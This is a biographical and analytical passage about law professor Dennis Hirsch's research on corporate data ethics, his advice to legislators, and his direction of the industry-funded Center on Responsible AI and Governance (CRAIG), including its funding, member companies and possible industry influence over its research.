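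The authors called policy "the missing middle layer". Companies had broad principles and made individual decisions, but they lacked rules in between to settle whole classes of cases. A credit card company, for example, might forbid using payments for counselling or medical care to set credit limits. Without such a rule, it has to debate fairness again for each new model and may treat similar projects differently.

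The Dutch codes of conduct had done this for privacy law, sector by sector. The American companies had no regulator to negotiate with, and each had to work out its own position.

The companies did have procedures. *What is ‘ethical AI’ and how can companies achieve it?* (2023), an essay by Hirsch and the philosopher Piers Norris Turner, a member of the team, described the more useful ones. It was republished by Ohio State News. Some companies appointed an ethics officer or set up a committee to decide hard cases. Others had data scientists fill in checklists, consulted academics and advocates, or assessed the likely effects of an algorithm before using it. Hirsch and Turner concluded that companies should concentrate on making decisions responsibly rather than expect principles to give them the right answers.

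The study cannot show whether any of this reduced harm, because the team relied on what people told them and did not evaluate the programmes or check whether engineers followed them. The team had looked for companies that took the subject seriously, and the groups that sent out the survey already worked on privacy and data issues. The team acknowledged that its results were probably more optimistic than a random sample would have produced. The figures are useful for learning what committed companies were thinking, but are of little use for describing American business as a whole.

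The study's funding is another concern. The authors disclosed a grant from an Ohio State risk institute and a gift from Facebook. They repeatedly used Facebook's Cambridge Analytica scandal as an example of what can go wrong, but the company still had an obvious interest in research on how companies could govern themselves.

The team released its report on 2 October 2020. In February 2021, the report won an honourable mention in the Future of Privacy Forum's awards for papers useful to policymakers, according to the programme's *2021 Highlights*. The forum was one of the five groups that had distributed the survey. The expanded version, *Business Data Ethics*, came out as a free book with a 2024 copyright date.

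### Ethics as a substitute for regulation

Critics often say that companies use ethics programmes to avoid regulation, and the study contains evidence for this. Some companies hoped that if they controlled the harms themselves, legislators would see no need for strict laws. One adviser thought a smart business would promote self-regulation "to stave off" badly written rules. Other companies expected regulation anyway and wanted to influence it, or to be ready before their competitors were.

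Hirsch and his co-authors replied that companies need both law and ethics management. In their 2024 book, they welcomed new laws on AI but argued that no law could cover everything in such a fast-changing field, and that laws work only if companies govern themselves responsibly. Hirsch and Turner argued more specifically in their essay that the law would eventually have to set "substantive benchmarks", and that experience with company procedures would help legislators work out what these should be.

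They also criticised OpenAI for releasing ChatGPT partly to find out how people would misuse it, and compared this to using the public as guinea pigs. When its chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the Senate for regulation in May 2023, they thought he was leaving too much responsibility to government.

This reply shows that Hirsch had not given up on the public standards he called for in 2020. It does not address companies that adopt ethics programmes to prevent such standards. If those companies succeed, legislators will not be able to use the lessons of the programmes.

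By the time the book came out, some governments had acted despite this. Colorado had banned unfair algorithmic discrimination in insurance, and New York City required independent bias audits of hiring algorithms. Most survey respondents had expected state regulation within five years, while fewer had expected federal regulation, and state regulation did come first. But as Hirsch and Turner noted, the emerging rules were mainly about process. An audit can show that an employer's algorithm rejects more women than men, but someone still has to decide how large a difference is acceptable.

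## Advising governments and directing the Center on Responsible AI and Governance

While studying companies, Hirsch also advised legislators and officials, mostly in Ohio. His biographies give most prominence to his testimony on AI governance before the FTC and the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology and the Law.

The Senate event was a roundtable discussion, which is less formal than the word "testimony" suggests. According to Senator Chris Coons's *Flake, Coons host roundtable discussion on privacy, consumer data protection* (2018), Coons and Jeff Flake, a Republican from Arizona, held it with eight panellists on 25 July 2018. Five of them worked for companies, including Microsoft, Intel and American Express. The others were a lobbyist for an industry coalition, a privacy advocate and Hirsch, the only academic. Ohio State University's *2018 Highlights* (2021) describes a "free flowing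 conversation" about existing and proposed privacy laws. Coons's office did not publish what each panellist recommended.

Still, Coons had heard from Hirsch more than two years before introducing the Algorithmic Fairness Act. This lends some support to Hirsch's claim that he helped inspire the bill, although the article he credits with doing so came out only in 2020. The biographies give neither the date of his testimony to the FTC nor his recommendations.

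In October 2019 Hirsch gave invited testimony to the Ohio Senate's judiciary committee on digital platforms, competition and privacy, according to Ohio State University's *2019 Highlights* (2021). In April 2020 he spoke to a committee that advised Wisconsin's consumer protection department on data privacy. According to the Program on Data and Governance, he discussed what advanced analytics implied for consumer protection law, which was also the subject of his Maryland article that year.

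Ohio's police could search for faces through a state database system, the Ohio Law Enforcement Gateway. Hirsch discussed the system on local radio in August 2019, and a month later he joined a task force preparing recommendations on facial recognition for the state's attorney general, Dave Yost. For the task force's 2020 report, he and Brian Ray, another law professor, wrote an appendix on checking police use of the technology through monitoring, auditing, enforcement and transparency.

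Hirsch was also the reporter, or chief drafter, for the Uniform Law Commission's committee on employee and student privacy. The commission, whose members are lawyers appointed by the states, writes model laws that any state legislature can adopt. In 2016 it approved the committee's act, which limits when employers and schools can demand access to a person's private online accounts. This was a more conventional privacy problem than predictive analytics, since an applicant who hands over a password knows what the employer will see.

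More recently, Hirsch has joined an OECD expert group on AI risk and accountability and the World Economic Forum's working group on AI governance. Ohio State University lists both memberships in his biography but does not describe his part in either group's work.

### Advice for companies

The companies in Hirsch's study had each been working out their own position on data ethics. In 2021 he, Brian Sampsel and Kirk Herath created the Ohio Data Ethics Working Group so that organisations could compare their approaches. Ohio State University's *Hirsch Provides Leadership to Ohio Data Ethics Working Group* reports that the members are nine companies and the university, which sends its chief data privacy officer and its head of data governance. The group meets every six weeks. Hirsch writes the curriculum and invites outside experts, and the members discuss cases in which a use of data is legal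 and technically possible but may still be wrong.

Like the Dutch negotiations over codes of conduct, the group regularly brings together companies from one place to work out what broad principles require. But no regulator takes part, and the members do not produce enforceable rules.

Hirsch has also written an introductory guide to responsible AI management, his newer name for much of what he had called data ethics management. He presented it on 7 November 2025 in a webinar hosted by the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF). FPF's *Responsible AI Management & CRAIG Webinar* (2025) describes a guide for managers who are about to begin this work. The guide sets out the structures, processes and company culture that support good decisions about AI, and draws on advice from a group of practitioners and scholars. Its emphasis on how to decide fits the conclusion he and Turner reached in 2023.

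Hirsch helped lead a national survey in which company officials said where responsible AI management had brought them the most value. Grabmeier reports in *Responsible AI practices help companies create value* that they put product quality first, ahead of lower legal and regulatory risk. Hirsch said his team had not expected this. The ranking shows what officials believed, which is weaker evidence than a measured improvement in the products would be.

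### How the centre works

In August 2025 the National Science Foundation gave Ohio State, Baylor, Northeastern and Rutgers universities a grant to set up the Center on Responsible AI and Governance (CRAIG). The grant was worth $1.47 million, according to Ohio State Alumni Magazine's *Guiding AI with values that protect us all*. Ohio State leads the centre, and Hirsch directs it and is responsible for the grant as principal investigator.

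Ohio State University's *TDAI Affiliate Faculty to Lead New NSF-Funded Center on Responsible AI* (2025) lists three colleagues who joined Hirsch at the centre: computer scientists Srinivasan Parthasarathy and Rajiv Ramnath, and Aravind Chandrasekaran from the business school. Parthasarathy and Chandrasekaran had both worked on the company study. The centre is unusual because it is in the law college, while Ohio State's three other centres of this type are all in engineering, according to a January 2026 notice from the law dean to the provost's office (Smith and Barnett, 2026, *CRAIG -- Moritz College of Law Center*).

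CRAIG is an Industry-University Cooperative Research Center (IUCRC). The NSF supports more than 80 of these, and CRAIG is the only one devoted to responsible AI. The NSF's $1.47 million pays for administration, the universities supply faculty, students and facilities, and member companies' dues pay for the research.

A large company pays $50,000 to join Ohio State University's *Center on Responsible AI and Governance (CRAIG)* and gets two votes on its Industry Advisory Board, while a smaller one pays $25,000 and gets one. CRAIG promises members early access to all the intellectual property from its research and a royalty-free licence to use it. The universities presumably remain the owners, since a company that owned the results would not need a licence. Members can also recruit the centre's students and, much like members of the Ohio working group, compare their practices in confidential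 sessions.

The centre tells prospective members that each dollar of dues yields an estimated $17 in research value, because it pools dues with NSF money and the universities' contributions. On that estimate, one full membership would yield $850,000 of research. Under the centre's published limits, its first four projects can have received at most $400,000 in total, so more than half of the $850,000 would have to come from overheads and the value the universities assign to their own contributions.

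The board chooses projects once a year. Ohio State University's *Request for Proposals* sets out the procedure for 2026. Academics and members first met to identify gaps in knowledge, and from 1 April faculty at the four universities could propose research to fill them. In May the centre's leaders and the members picked eight to ten finalists, commented on their plans and helped them find a partner at another of the universities. The finalists gave 20-minute pitches at Ohio State in early June. The members then decided which projects to fund, usually with $50,000 to $75,000 for one year.

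### The first projects and members

The call for proposals invited research on auditing AI systems, attacking them to find weaknesses, and protecting the data they use. It also sought research on whether governance slows innovation or helps it, and on how to measure whether a company's governance practices are effective. Legal scholars could propose research on gaps in regulation or on who should pay when an AI agent injures someone. Social scientists could propose studies of AI's energy use or its effects on workers' skills and health.

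The board chose four projects for 2026–27. Three come from computer science and concern AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, such as searching a company's files and acting on what they find. The fourth comes from the business school and is about whether lean methods, which manufacturers use to cut waste, can help companies extend responsible AI across their operations.

Ramnath leads one of the computer science projects, Agent-Guard, which its full title describes as "natural language-enforced data access auditing". For example, a company might write in plain English that an agent handling insurance claims may not open employees' medical records, and the system would check what the agent had opened against that rule. If it works, the people who write a company's policies could set limits on an agent without programming them.

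None of the four projects selected was in law, ethics or social science, although the director is a law professor and about half of the call for proposals covered these subjects. Without the rejected proposals, it is impossible to tell whether the members turned down such work or academics proposed little of it. Ohio State researchers lead all four projects, despite the effort to pair finalists from different universities.

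The centre had reported no findings by late 2026, as expected for one-year projects due to start in August or September. Northeastern University's *Meet CRAIG, Northeastern’s groundbreaking responsible AI center* listed six member companies: Meta, Nationwide, Honda Research, Cisco, Worthington Steel and Bread Financial. By November 2026 there were eleven. Bread Financial was no longer on the list, and Ford, Merck, Cardinal Health, American Family Insurance, Fortive and NetJets had joined. Government agencies and non-profit organisations can also be members, but all eleven were companies.

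Over five years, the centre also plans to support 30 doctoral researchers and reach hundreds of other students through summer programmes and courses.

### Who steers the research

CRAIG studies how companies should develop and use AI, and its member companies choose its research topics. Meta, which builds AI models, can vote on whether the centre examines the liability of firms that build them. Meta, then called Facebook, had made a gift to Hirsch's earlier study, but CRAIG's members get a formal say in return for their money.

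A company can benefit from this without interfering with anyone's findings. If members consistently prefer tools they can use to studies that might embarrass them, awkward subjects would go unexamined even if every paper were honest. John Basl, a philosopher who directs the Northeastern site, wants to measure what happens when a whole industry relies on one AI model to make decisions. Basl says that hiring managers have different prejudices, so a candidate whom one dislikes can try another, but a single model would turn that person away everywhere. The question matters for insurance, and two of the members are insurers, but none of the first four projects is about it.

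Companies name the problems, pick the projects and give each research team an adviser. Applicants must explain how members could use the results, and reviewers score them on "responsiveness to industry needs". Cansu Canca, who directs Northeastern's Responsible AI Practice, said the arrangement lets academics keep their usual rigour "without raising any doubt that industry influences our research". Given the companies' role, that is hard to accept as it stands, though it is more plausible if she meant only what researchers conclude once a project is under way.

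Hirsch argues that companies should be involved because they know the technology and the difficulties of governing it, and because they will put the research into practice. He had said much the same about 3M's employees and pollution. In Ohio State University's *Ohio State Receives Funding for New Center on Responsible AI*, he said that government agencies would understand the public values at stake and that academics would bring "commitment to science and objectivity". No agency is a member yet, so the academics also have to supply the understanding of public values.

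The case for academics working with companies is also practical. Basl says that companies have the means to comply with existing laws but not to do the research that responsible AI needs. According to Canca, responsible AI is typically the first thing a company cuts from an AI project. Academics who refused to work with companies would stay independent of them but lose access to the systems and data they need to study.

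The centre's rules offer some protection against company influence. Academics write the proposals and do the work to scholarly standards. The research must be "pre-competitive", meaning that it serves the members in general and does not develop one firm's product. No single company can control which projects are chosen. If all eleven members pay the full fee, Meta has two of the 22 votes, and most of the others buy AI more than they sell it. A carmaker or an insurer may well want to know where a supplier's model fails. But the members are less likely to disagree about research that could lead to stricter rules for all of them.

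The call for proposals does not include a rule on conflicts of interest or guarantee the right to publish results that members dislike. The membership agreement may cover both. Hirsch's own work on codes of conduct suggests giving outside groups a place in the negotiations as a further safeguard. A privacy or consumer group could join CRAIG, but the cheapest listed membership costs $25,000 and carries one vote.

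Members also gain a better reputation, which the centre advertises as a benefit of joining. In return, according to an Ohio State University recruitment sheet, they commit to advising on research, voting, meeting students and using the optional training. They do not have to adopt any of the findings or change how they use AI. When he wrote about BP's green advertising, Hirsch had himself raised the problem of companies gaining a better reputation without changing their practices.

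### "Responsible AI is successful AI"

Hirsch told the alumni magazine that "Responsible AI is successful AI", arguing from environmental history that society will not put up with irresponsible behaviour for long. He now extends his comparison with pollution to AI, and thinks that the lessons of environmental law can help to protect people "without crushing innovation". In October 2025 he told Axios that people would achieve AI's promise only by "squarely facing and actively addressing" its risks, and that they did not yet have the knowledge or the workforce to do so. Axios' *Ohio State preps for an AI-driven future* describes the centre's main role as academic.

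This is a reasonable prediction about a whole industry over several decades, but it is less convincing as advice to a single company. Factories polluted profitably for generations before the laws of the 1970s, and airborne lead fell after Congress had acted. Society did lose patience, but it took legislation to make polluters pay. A company that expects weak AI laws for the next ten years could conclude that it can wait, and Canca's remark about what companies cut first suggests that many do. Hirsch's survey on product quality is more relevant here than the history, because it offers companies a reason to act that does not depend on the law.

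On 3 October 2025, a few weeks after the NSF award, Ohio State formally invested Hirsch as the Lawrence "Larry" Herman Professor in Law. The Translational Data Analytics Institute reported at the time that he still directed the Program on Data and Governance and co-directed a group of researchers on responsible data science. The group had more than 100 members, according to an earlier Ohio State biography. His current biography mentions the new centre but neither of these roles. He teaches AI Law and Policy, The Governance of AI, Privacy Law and Property Law.
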